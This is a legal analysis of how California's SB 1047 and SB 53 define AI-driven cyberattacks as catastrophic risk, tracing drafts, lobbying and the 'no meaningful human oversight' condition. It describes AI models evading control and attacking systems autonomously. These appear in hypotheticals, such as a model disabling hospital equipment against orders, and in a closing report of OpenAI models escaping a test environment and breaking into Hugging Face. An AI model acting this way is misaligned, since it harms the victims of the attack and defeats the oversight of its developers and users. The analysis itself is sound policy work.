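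A pipeline wholly outside California qualifies if the state depends on it. For example, if a pipeline in Arizona feeds another that supplies fuel to southern California, losing the Arizona pipeline could cause a severe shortage in the state. A pipeline that supplies only New England probably does not qualify, unless "in the state" is read so narrowly that damage to New England's economic security is enough. A court would have had good reason to reject that reading, because it would make the California bill cover economically important infrastructure all over the world.

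Once an out-of-state pipeline qualified, the harm from an attack on it would not have had to occur in California, because the cyberattack category set a minimum amount of harm but did not limit where it occurred. Much of the damage from an attack on the Arizona pipeline might have been in Arizona.

### Is the definition too broad?

The strongest evidence against this kind of definition comes from federal attempts to apply it. After 2001, the Department of Homeland Security asked states and territories to nominate critical assets for a national database. According to the Congressional Research Service, the database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks listed alongside nuclear plants and dams, and could not be sure that the database included the truly critical assets. States also counted assets differently. San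 Francisco's whole light rail system was entered as one asset, while New York City's subway stations were entered separately.

Congress responded by requiring better quality control and a shorter, classified list. Officials started to judge assets by the deaths, economic losses, length of evacuation and national security damage that their loss would cause. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the highest category. But some states had refused to take part, and several told auditors that they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a complex system failing. CISA and others told the auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use.

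Another criticism is that federal policy has expanded the concept well beyond the "minimum operations" of 1998, as the Congressional Research Service notes in an earlier edition of the same report. Biden's memorandum defined "criticality" as a degree of importance or necessity but, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, gave agencies no standard way to measure it. California has had the same difficulty. In guidance for state agencies, the California Department of Technology (2018) acknowledged that detailed criteria for recognizing critical infrastructure vary, and required only a minimum set of considerations.

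The argument for a flexible test is that what people depend on changes. A company that nobody considered critical ten years ago may now process half of a state's prescriptions, and a fixed list would omit it until somebody revised the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure and Key Assets*, written during George W. Bush's presidency, warned that unclear criteria could lead agencies to protect too many facilities or the wrong ones, but that an arbitrary limit could cause them to miss a dangerous vulnerability. It added that clear criteria would be especially important if agencies meant to enforce security regulations.

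Federal practice has moved partly toward the flexible view. A database for emergency planning includes truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals, which are unimportant on most days but could be needed in a disaster. In 2019 CISA published a set of 55 "national critical functions," such as supplying water, to help it look beyond individual facilities. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, CISA officials intended the functions to show how a failure in one system could spread across the 16 sectors. This approach suits cyberattacks, because a flaw in one widely used program can stop many organizations that each look unimportant on their own.

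None of these critics was writing about SB 1047, and the federal experience only partly applies to it. The department was building an inventory, and its vague definition made that inventory bad. SB 1047 needed no inventory, and its harm thresholds would have excluded the petting zoos. But a mistake in a federal database may waste some of the money meant for protecting infrastructure, while a mistake under SB 1047 could have decided whether a company owed a large penalty. The remark about clear criteria for enforcement therefore fully applies to SB 1047.

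The thresholds would not have helped with the hard cases among the six targets, because an attack on a payment network, a cloud provider or a car maker can easily cost more than $500 million. The main question in court would then have been whether the victim was critical infrastructure. The Legislature could have given developers more warning than the word "debilitating" did by adding examples, adopting the federal sectors with a size limit, or letting a state agency designate systems without limiting the definition to those systems.

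## When and why did the infrastructure qualifier disappear?

On 27 February 2025, five months after the veto of SB 1047, SB 53 already lacked the words "on critical infrastructure". At that point, SB 53 was still mainly meant to protect whistleblowers. The condition that a model must act with no meaningful human oversight was added in September, less than two weeks before the Legislature passed the bill.

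Legislative staff explained the September changes in general terms, as an effort to meet opponents' concerns. No reason for leaving out critical infrastructure appears in the committee and floor analyses of SB 53, or in the statements by Wiener and the letters from supporters and opponents quoted there. Any explanation of the omission is therefore an inference from the dates and the wording.

### The drafts of SB 53

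Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January, and it stayed in the Senate Rules Committee until he amended it on 27 February. LegiScan lists six more sets of amendments, the last on 5 September. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) has the February wording, because it is a copy of the bill collected on 5 March, before the next amendment.

| Text | Cyberattack wording | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial threshold | Incidents |
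|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million in damage | One attack or a series |
| SB 53, 27 February and 27 March 2025 | "A cyberattack" | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No limit |
| 8 July | The capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | More than 100 | As in February | A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct |
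| 17 July | As on 8 July | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | As on 8 July |
| 2 September | Probably as on 17 July | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Probably as on 17 July |
| 5 September, later enacted | A cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |

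In February the bill defined "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model would result in the listed amount of harm through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a crime by a model acting with "limited human intervention", or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The cyberattack entry was just "A cyberattack", without SB 1047's limit on the target or its requirement that the model conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it.

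The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the 27 March version, contains the same list. The versions before and after the 23 May amendment both lack the qualifier, so that amendment did not remove it.

On 8 July Wiener turned the bill into a transparency law and renamed critical risk "catastrophic risk". *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes how he split the definition into an amount of harm and a list of four "dangerous capabilities". Because the list now described what a model could do, "a cyberattack" became the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

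Under that wording, help of any kind or amount with a cyberattack was enough if the harm was large, whereas the entry for weapons covered only "expert-level" assistance. The July text also loosened the required connection between the developer and the harm, from "result in" to "materially contribute to". But it required the harm to come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The February text had not said whether losses from unrelated attacks could be added together.

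The committee's amendments, which went into the bill on 17 July, lowered the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Staff explained most of the other amendments at length but not this one. The committee also replaced "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" and defined property to include intangible property. It appears not to have changed the wording on cyberattacks or on the number of incidents.

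What the bill said about cyberattacks on 2 September is less certain. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly floor analysis of that version, gives the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion but not the clause itself. It still describes "safety and security protocols" and rulemaking by the Attorney General, both of which the 5 September text replaced. This suggests that the autonomy condition also first appeared in the 5 September text. However, parts of the analysis were out of date. Its summary includes duties for operators of computing clusters, which were in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

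*SB 53* (2025), the floor analysis of the 5 September version, doesn't settle the date either. Its list of recent amendments includes the merging of dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk. It also includes the higher revenue threshold of $500 million, which was already in the 2 September version, so the list must cover more than one round of changes.

### Was the omission an oversight?

The February text drew on SB 1047. The definition of "employee" in AGORA's copy includes contractors who deal with "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". SB 53 used these terms without defining any of them, though SB 1047 had defined them all. They look like leftovers from SB 1047's whistleblower provisions that somebody forgot to update.

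The entry for crimes by models also follows SB 1047 closely, including its list of mental states and its wording on soliciting or aiding a crime. Since the drafters kept this much of one category, they probably cut the cyberattack category to two words on purpose.

The drafter may have dropped the qualifier only to shorten the list, not to cover attacks on retailers or car makers. Keeping it would have meant adding SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure as well. The February bill was short, and it used its definition of harm only to determine what an employee could report without retaliation.

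The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee were concerned about critical infrastructure that depends on AI models, and such infrastructure could fail without any cyberattack. They wrote that foundation models "increasingly power critical infrastructure" in fields such as healthcare and finance, and gave this as a reason to protect employees who warn of danger. Elsewhere they listed "cyberattacks at scale" among the risks of large models, without specifying a target.

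### Did the higher threshold replace the qualifier?

The qualifier may have disappeared because the larger minimum loss made it unnecessary. The February text that dropped the qualifier also raised the threshold from $500 million to $1 billion. In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the "high threshold" meant the bill would capture only "the most dire situations". Nothing else in the legislative record comes closer to a stated reason, but the staff wrote this more than four months after the omission and were describing the definition as a whole.

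The explanation also has a logical gap, because a minimum loss and a limit on targets exclude different attacks. A minimum loss excludes a minor attack on a power company, while a limit on targets excludes even an enormous attack on a clothing chain. SB 1047 had both limits. Doubling the minimum loss means that fewer attacks on ordinary businesses meet the definition, but the most expensive ones still do. When the committee lowered the casualty threshold in July, nobody restored the infrastructure wording to compensate.

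### Could a disclosure law afford a wider definition?

A broad definition burdens developers less when the law requires less of them. Under SB 1047, the definition of critical harm could have stopped a company from releasing a model. The February 2025 version of SB 53 protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities posed a critical risk. If "a cyberattack" was too broad, the main effect was to protect some additional warnings.

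Industry's reaction fits this explanation. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the bill before its hearing on 8 April. In July, after Wiener had added requirements for safety protocols, public reports and incident reporting, business groups objected to the cyberattack wording in detail. They may not have been paying much attention in the spring, but they also had much less to lose then.

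A whistleblower law does not need a wide definition, though. SB 1047's employee protections relied on its narrow definition of critical harm. SB 53 also doubled the minimum loss, which narrowed the definition in that respect. The explanation shows why dropping the qualifier had little downside, but not why anyone wanted to drop it.

The drafters may have removed the qualifier because it was hard to apply. An engineer worried about a model's hacking skills would have struggled to tell whether a payment network or a cloud provider counted as critical infrastructure, and could have lost legal protection by guessing wrong. But nobody in SB 53's record complains that "critical infrastructure" is vague, and Newsom did not object to SB 1047's list of harms when he vetoed it. The drafters also kept other vague terms, including "cyberattack".

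### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 on the safe development and use of AI, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the dangers it might pose. For example, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets, or evade human control through deception.

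SB 53's February list resembles the order's list. Both have weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control in the same sequence, but SB 53 adds crimes by models, taken from SB 1047, before evasion. SB 1047 had no category for models evading control, so that entry must have come from somewhere else. The definitions of a foundation model are even more similar. SB 53 required a model to be trained on broad data, to use self-supervision (learning from data that people have not labeled) and to be applicable "across a wide range of contexts", and the order's definition has nearly identical phrases.

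The order covered cyber operations whether or not they targeted infrastructure, but it required a danger to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The federal definition of critical infrastructure lists the same interests. Someone condensing the order into a list for a state bill could easily have kept "cyberattack" and relied on the thresholds for deaths and damage to cover those interests.

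President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about five weeks before the February amendment. The revocation would not have stopped a Californian drafter from borrowing the order's language, and might have been a reason to do so. In his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener accused the new administration of "shredding the guardrails" against the risks of advanced AI. He did not name the order or say that he was copying it.

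The main weakness of this explanation is that SB 1047 also came after the order, yet had the qualifier throughout. The order could therefore have been a model for a simpler list, but it did not require one. On this evidence, a drafter most likely condensed SB 1047's categories with the federal order in mind, for a bill in which a broad definition placed little burden on developers.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

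The report by Newsom's working group cannot explain the omission, because the qualifier was already missing from the bill's February 2025 text. The group released a draft for public comment in March and published the final version on 17 June. Wiener or his staff could have known the group's thinking earlier, but nothing in the record shows that this influenced the definition.

The report may help to explain why the qualifier stayed out. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report warned of growing evidence for risks including "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". "Hacking" covers an attack on a retailer as well as one on a power grid. Wiener quoted the same words in his statement for the July hearing, and the bill's findings use similar ones. The Secure AI Project and its allies also quoted the report's words, and described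 these risks as the ones SB 53 was meant to address.

The July wording on assistance may also owe something to the report, which quoted the model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the card, Google described a "critical capability level" for cyber risks, which a model would reach if it could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and so cut attackers' costs by a factor of ten or more. Google's definition covered attacks on any target. SB 53's July text used the same verb but left out "significantly" and "high impact".

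The committee's staff also described cyber risk broadly. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, they warned of attacks on "people, organizations, and critical infrastructure such as power grids". Staff were therefore aware of infrastructure as one target among several, but they did not propose restoring the qualifier.

### What opponents objected to in July

A coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups wrote to Wiener on 12 July that it would oppose the bill unless he amended it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced most of its reasons. The coalition argued that the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", or to commit a crime with "limited human intervention", was widely available in existing software. In its view, the definition covered harms that people could already cause with ordinary computers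 rather than the new dangers of advanced AI.

The coalition used attacks on infrastructure as an example of an old risk, pointing out that criminals can already disrupt critical infrastructure with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). It did not ask for the infrastructure qualifier back, and restoring the qualifier would not have met this objection, because an attack on a power company with conventional tools is no more specific to AI than an attack on a shop.

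The coalition wanted a narrower safety protocol that left out several kinds of risk, including "cyber threats". Many of its objections correspond to changes the Legislature had made by 5 September.

| The coalition's objection in July | The text of 5 September |
|---|---|
| "Scheme, or course of conduct" greatly expands the bill | Only harm from a single incident counts |
| Existing software can already "assist in a cyberattack" | The model must engage in the cyberattack itself, with no meaningful human oversight |
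| "Limited human intervention" is too broad | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| The protocol should not cover public information | Excludes information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
| The protocol should not cover immaterial contributions | Excludes harm from combined software if the model did not materially contribute |
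| The bill uses three overlapping terms for risk | Dangerous capability becomes part of catastrophic risk |
| The protocol should not cover cyber threats | Cyberattacks stay, subject to the autonomy condition |

The coalition also wanted the protocol to leave out theft by deception, but that stayed in as "theft by false pretense". Still, the match is too close to be a coincidence, so the autonomy condition looks like a compromise between removing cyberattacks and leaving the July wording as it was.

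Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, complained that companies might be investigated for what a model "might enable" instead of what it had done. This complaint also fits the later change from a list of capabilities to a list of things a model does, although the final definition still concerns future risks. Its letter is weaker evidence than the coalition's because it partly addresses an older bill. For example, Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the July text no longer contained.

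### Why "assist" became harder to keep

The word "assist" mattered more after the committee's 17 July amendments than when the coalition wrote its letter on 12 July. At the time of the letter, as the coalition acknowledged, dangerous capabilities mattered only when they led to a catastrophic risk. The amendments attached duties to the capabilities themselves.

The bill would now have required large developers to set thresholds for deciding whether a model had a dangerous capability, and to publish whether the model had passed them. The first time a model passed one, the developer would have had to report a critical safety incident to the Attorney General, even if nobody had been harmed. The bill's minimums for deaths and damage were in its definition of catastrophic risk, so they did not apply to the capability of assisting in a cyberattack.

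Almost any model that writes software can help with some cyberattack, if only by fixing a bug in the attackers' code. The bill let developers choose their own thresholds, but a company that chose a high one would have had to defend it in public under a definition that covered any assistance. Merging the list into catastrophic risk removed this problem, because a capability then mattered only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

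The merger alone did not require removing "assist". The Legislature could have kept the word and relied on the new thresholds, or limited the clause to expert-level assistance, as it did for weapons. Instead, it excluded human-directed attacks from the cyberattack clause.

### Can marginal risk explain the autonomy condition?

The working group had recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger that foundation models add to what earlier technologies already made possible. The July coalition relied on this idea, which is a reasonable argument for the autonomy condition. Criminals have long been able to get hacking help from manuals, search engines and each other, but they have not had a tool that could plan and run a major attack on its own.

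Committee staff came close to this argument when they explained the list of harms. They wrote that a frontier model can find exploitable flaws "autonomously", and that the ability to work with little or no human prompting lets models commit crimes in ways earlier technologies could not. But they also treated the help models give people as new, noting in the same passage that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, while a frontier model can write the malicious code.

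The passage appears in the July analysis and again in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. By then the cyberattack clause no longer covered a model that only wrote malicious code for a criminal. Staff had updated the list of harms but not their explanation of it, so the passage is very unlikely to be the reason for the change.

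The treatment of weapons also suggests that the Legislature did not adopt autonomy as its general test of marginal risk. SB 53 still covers a model that gives people expert-level assistance with a biological or chemical weapon, even if they supervise the model closely. There may be a good reason for treating weapons differently from software. Most software work has legitimate uses, and security staff need much of the same help as attackers, whereas few people have an honest need for instructions on releasing a nerve agent. But nobody made this argument in the analyses or the letters they quote.

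### Who asked for autonomy?

The September analysis gives the only official reason for the change, which is that the author narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its examples include "narrowing and refining various definitions", dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. The autonomy condition was thus one part of a much larger set of concessions, and staff did not mention it separately or say who had proposed it.

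San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Wiener talked with TechNet. The trade group joined others in calling for amendments in July, and it signed the coalition's September letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. That makes TechNet a likely source of pressure to remove "assist". But the coalition did not propose the words "no meaningful human oversight" in its July letter, and the newspaper does not connect TechNet with them.

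The same article reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave technical assistance on the bill. When the July committee added a revenue threshold, it had already cited a transparency proposal that Anthropic published that month. In that proposal, Anthropic wanted developers to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from models acting autonomously in ways their developers did not intend, but it did not list cyberattacks directed by people. SB 53's September definition similarly separates help with weapons from autonomous conduct, so Anthropic may have influenced it. In its letter supporting the final bill, Anthropic praises the disclosure rules and describes catastrophic risk only in general terms.

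The wording probably has two sources. "Oversight, intervention, or supervision" comes from SB 1047's category on crimes by models, where the oversight only had to be "limited". The stricter standard resembles the one in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state's legislature passed in June 2025. That bill's definition of critical harm covered crimes by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" and had no separate category for cyberattacks. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills in July and found their definitions of risk similar, and by September the definitions were even closer. No one in the California record gives matching New York as a reason for the wording, though it would have appealed to companies that expected to follow both laws.

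The new text appears to have satisfied the coalition on this point. In its September letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition thanked Wiener for recent improvements. It still objected to the focus on large companies, the penalties, the protection of trade secrets and the whistleblower rules, but it no longer complained about the definition of a cyberattack. The bill's three sponsors continued to support it, and Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, joined the supporters. No supporter defends or criticizes the autonomy condition in the statements included in the committee's analysis.

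Anyone who wanted to do so had little time. The new text appeared on Friday 5 September, and staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions before the hearing the following Thursday. At that hearing, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes per witness. The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

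## Does SB 53 reach more cyberattacks than SB 1047, or fewer?

SB 53 covers fewer cyberattacks than SB 1047 would have. It applies to attacks on any target, but only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. SB 1047's category for crimes by models would have covered most large attacks by models acting with little oversight, whatever the target. SB 53 therefore added little by not requiring the target to be critical infrastructure. Its oversight condition also excludes human-directed attacks on infrastructure, which SB 1047 would have covered.

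### The enacted definition

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, including storing or using it, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three listed things.

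Item (A) is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Item (B) is "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision that is either a cyberattack" or the crime of murder, assault, extortion or theft. Item (C) is evading the control of the model's developer or user.

In item (B), the autonomy condition comes before the word "either", so it describes the conduct that the clause then divides into cyberattacks and crimes. A court would have to move the condition within the sentence to apply it to the crimes alone. In the July 2025 draft, cyberattacks and crimes were separate items, and only the item on crimes mentioned human intervention.

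Another condition in item (B), that the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, does apply only to the listed crimes. A cyberattack doesn't have to be a crime, so the Attorney General would not need to match it to a section of the Penal Code or show anything like criminal intent.

Published summaries interpret the clause the same way. Goodwin describes it as covering cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight", and the Future of Privacy Forum as covering criminal conduct or a cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* puts "autonomous" before the whole list, which starts with cyberattacks. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, shortens the item to "autonomous crime". The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) repeats the statute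 almost word for word. Nobody seems to have found the grammar difficult, though these summaries are short and don't discuss other readings.

The Future of Privacy Forum misstates how much harm the statute requires. It lists the minimum for deaths and damage as the first of four alternatives, which would mean that an autonomous cyberattack counted however little damage it did. In the statute, the minimum applies to each of the other three.

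A lawyer arguing that the act covers human-directed attacks could first cite its findings, which warn of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking as an example. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally. But the definition already covers some malicious uses as written. Someone who orders a model to attack a power company and then leaves it unsupervised is using it maliciously, and so is someone who gets a model's help with a nerve agent. Liberal interpretation may help a court choose between two possible meanings of "meaningful", but it does not allow the court to delete the condition.

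### Two kinds of target and two kinds of control

The table below compares the final text of SB 1047, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 and SB 53 as enacted. It covers only models that all three texts apply to and attacks that do enough harm to meet each text's minimum.

| Attack | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed, on infrastructure | Yes, if the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Yes | No |
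| Human-directed, on another target | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Autonomous, on infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous, on another target | Usually yes, as a crime by a model | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's July draft covered the most cyberattacks because its wording, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", limited neither the target nor the attacker. If criminals used a model's help to shut down a power company or a clothing chain, the attack would have counted under that draft but does not count under the enacted law. The September amendment removed more than the July draft had added to SB 1047's coverage, since it also excluded human-directed attacks on infrastructure, which had counted since February 2024.

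In the last row, SB 53 is only slightly broader than SB 1047. For cyberattacks, it drops the mental-state requirement in AGORA's text of SB 1047, so the Attorney General would not have to argue about whether a model can intend anything. But a cyberattack is deliberate by ordinary definition, so few attacks would meet SB 53's standard but not SB 1047's.

SB 53 also does little to cover attacks that leave property intact. If a model acting alone floods an online retailer with traffic and costs it $1.2 billion in sales, the attack is a kind that SB 53 covers. But the loss still has to be damage to property or loss of property, so the developer can argue, much as it could have under SB 1047, that lost sales are neither.

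The table also doesn't show some attacks that are neither fully autonomous nor closely directed. SB 1047's category on crimes required that human oversight be "limited", while SB 53 requires that there be no meaningful oversight. If a criminal checks on a model every hour and corrects its worst mistakes while it attacks the clothing chain, his supervision is limited but probably meaningful, so SB 1047 would have covered the attack and SB 53 does not.

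SB 53 can still cover an attack that began under human direction if the model evades control. For example, a gang might tell a model to copy a hospital's patient records, and the model might ignore the gang's orders to stop and disable the hospital's equipment. This attack would fall under item (C), which has no autonomy condition. If a user instead tricks the model into ignoring the developer's safeguards, it is harder to say that the model evaded control, because the user got around the safeguards and the model did what the user wanted.

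Item (A) might occasionally also cover a human-directed attack. If a model gave expert help to hackers who opened the valves at a chlorine plant, a prosecutor could argue that it had assisted in the release of a chemical weapon. A court might well hold that industrial chlorine in a storage tank isn't a weapon. The argument also would not extend to attacks on power grids or payment networks.

### When is human oversight "meaningful"?

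SB 53 does not define "meaningful". The hard cases are attacks in which a person chooses the target and approves some of the steps. Suppose a criminal tells a model to shut down a regional water company. Over six hours the model finds a way into the company's network, steals passwords, reaches the pump controls and turns off the pumps. The model pauses three times for approval, and each time the criminal gives it within seconds.

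A developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight, because the criminal chose the victims and had three chances to stop the attack. The statute lists oversight, intervention and supervision as alternatives after the word "no", so the condition fails if any one of them was present. The bill's history also helps the developer. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 used "limited" for crimes by models. When the Legislature replaced it with "no meaningful", it presumably meant to exclude some attacks with limited human involvement.

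The Attorney General could reply that "meaningful" must exclude some human involvement, since otherwise the Legislature could have written "no human oversight". Someone gives the first order in almost every attack, so if that order counted as oversight, item (B) would cover only attacks that a model starts by itself. Most of those would already count as evading the control of the developer or user, so item (B) would add little.

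The condition also concerns oversight of the model's conduct, which only begins with the choice of a target. In the example, the model decided how to enter the network, which accounts to use and when to act, and a person who approves such steps without understanding them is hardly supervising them.

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seem to have had a similar idea of autonomy. In September the committee linked the danger of new crimes to models' ability to work with "minimal or no human prompting". It also quoted a description of AI agents as acting "with little to no human oversight". Both phrases allow for some human involvement, though the committee wasn't directly interpreting the clause in either case.

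Choosing the target is probably not enough to make oversight meaningful, because if it were, item (B) would be nearly useless. Approving the step that does the damage, while understanding what it will do, probably is enough. In the water company example, the attack was human-directed if the criminal knowingly agreed to turn off the pumps, but the Attorney General has the better argument if all three requests were about passwords.

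As with SB 1047, it is somewhat unclear whose oversight counts. Item (C) refers to the developer and the user, while item (B) uses only the word "human", so the natural reading is that anyone's oversight counts, including the attacker's. Counting only the developer's oversight would also restore coverage of most of the human-directed attacks that the Legislature had just excluded.

This uncertainty matters less when a developer assesses a model before release, because the developer is considering what the model could do rather than classifying a past attack. If a model can shut down a water company with three careless approvals, it can almost certainly do so without any. The developer should therefore treat that ability as a possible source of catastrophic risk, even if the developer expects most criminals to watch the model closely.

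After an attack, however, the developer may have to decide whether the harm came from a catastrophic risk and the attack must be reported to OES on that ground. The answer could depend on how often the attacker replied to the model and how much he understood. A developer that hosts the model may have records of the exchange, but if criminals run the model on their own computers, the developer may know almost nothing about how they supervised it.

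Testing whether a model can carry out attacks autonomously also doesn't replace testing whether it can help human attackers. A model might lose track of the steps and fail to complete an attack by itself, yet explain industrial control systems well enough to make a mediocre hacker dangerous. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider this ability if the model could give precise instructions for attacks on infrastructure.

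### Other differences that affect infrastructure

**Location.** The words "in the state" tied SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure to effects in California. SB 53 has no equivalent, so an autonomous attack on a power grid in Poland can count. SB 1047 could already reach some foreign attacks, though, because its category on crimes by models did not limit where an attack happened. The change would have mattered most for human-directed attacks on foreign infrastructure. The July draft covered those, but the autonomy condition now excludes them.

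SB 1047 would have let the state add together the damage from a series of cyberattacks on infrastructure. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and it doesn't define "incident". The difference matters because much infrastructure consists of many small organizations. Suppose a model acting alone attacks one rural hospital after another for two months and does $25 million in damage at each of 50 hospitals. The total is $1.25 billion, but the damage at each hospital is far below SB 53's minimum.

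The Attorney General could argue that one continuous operation by one model is one incident. This argument is harder to make because the July draft also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the Legislature removed those words. It would be much easier to argue that there was one incident if a single malicious software update had disabled all 50 hospitals on the same morning, even though the damage would be just as widespread.

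SB 53 is clearer than SB 1047 about casualties. It apparently counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet its threshold. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether that amounted to "mass casualties". SB 53 would plainly apply to an autonomous attack on a water treatment plant that made 300 people seriously ill but killed nobody, although it leaves "serious injury" undefined.

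SB 53's fixed casualty minimum also excludes smaller disasters that SB 1047 might have covered. An attack that killed 30 people by cutting power to a hospital could reasonably have counted as mass casualties under SB 1047, but it would not meet SB 53's minimum unless enough other people were seriously injured. A frontier developer might still have to report the attack as a loss of control that caused death, a category with no minimum number of victims.

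SB 53's financial minimum is $1 billion, while SB 1047's was $500 million. An autonomous attack that destroys $700 million of a power company's equipment and hurts nobody would therefore have met SB 1047's minimum, but it doesn't meet SB 53's. SB 1047's minimum would have risen with inflation, unlike SB 53's, but at 3 percent a year it would have taken more than 23 years to reach $1 billion.

Whether a cyberattack qualifies may depend more on the kind of loss than on the amount. SB 1047's cyberattack category referred to "damage" without mentioning property, which supported counting the cost of a shutdown. SB 53 requires damage to or loss of property, but it defines property to include intangible property, so destroyed data and stolen money should count. It is less clear that revenue lost during a pipeline shutdown would count, since the pipeline company never owned that money.

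One passage in the committee's September analysis still describes the minimum as damage to "rights in money or property", the broader wording of the July draft. A lawyer could cite it to argue that lost revenue counts. It would be weak evidence, because the analysis gives the enacted wording elsewhere and the passage seems to be left over from an older version.

The September analysis lists lost equity value among the exclusions from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the enacted law puts that exclusion in a separate section, 22757.16, and repeats it for the whistleblower rules in section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. If an attack destroys $300 million of a utility's equipment and the company's shares lose $4 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. SB 1047 had no such rule, though developers could have argued that a fall in share price mostly reflects other losses, and that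 counting both would count the same harm twice.

SB 53 covers only the three items on its list, whereas SB 1047 also had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The catch-all could have included a deadly human-directed attack on insulin pumps, or one on a power grid in which the model helped without giving precise instructions. SB 53 covers neither unless the model evades control.

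SB 53's shorter list of crimes doesn't cover some autonomous attacks that reach their target without using computers. If a model directed drones to burn down electrical substations, the damage would come from fire rather than a cyberattack, and arson is not on the list. SB 1047's category on crimes by models could have covered such an attack. So could the July draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized as including any "serious or violent felony". Under the enacted text, the attack would have to qualify in another way, for instance as murder or extortion.

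SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which was not among SB 1047's three exclusions. If the American military used a model, without closely supervising it, to disable an enemy's power grid, the developer would not have to treat that risk as catastrophic under state law. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal operations, state agencies or foreign governments. It probably doesn't apply if criminals steal a federal hacking tool and use it on a Californian hospital, because the harm comes from the criminals' activity. Under a separate provision, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

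The Labor Code's whistleblower protections use their own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models rather than frontier models, so a covered employee of a frontier developer can also warn about one of its smaller models. But the definition repeats the autonomy condition. If an employee discovers that a gang is directing a model step by step to attack hospitals, the attack would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if many patients might die.

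### Is the trigger too narrow?

Criticism of SB 53's cyber coverage grew after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. OpenAI has said that its model found ways onto the internet without human direction, according to *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (KTVU, 2026). The law can therefore be too narrow even for autonomous attacks, and the more obvious obstacle to coverage is the minimum amount of harm it requires.

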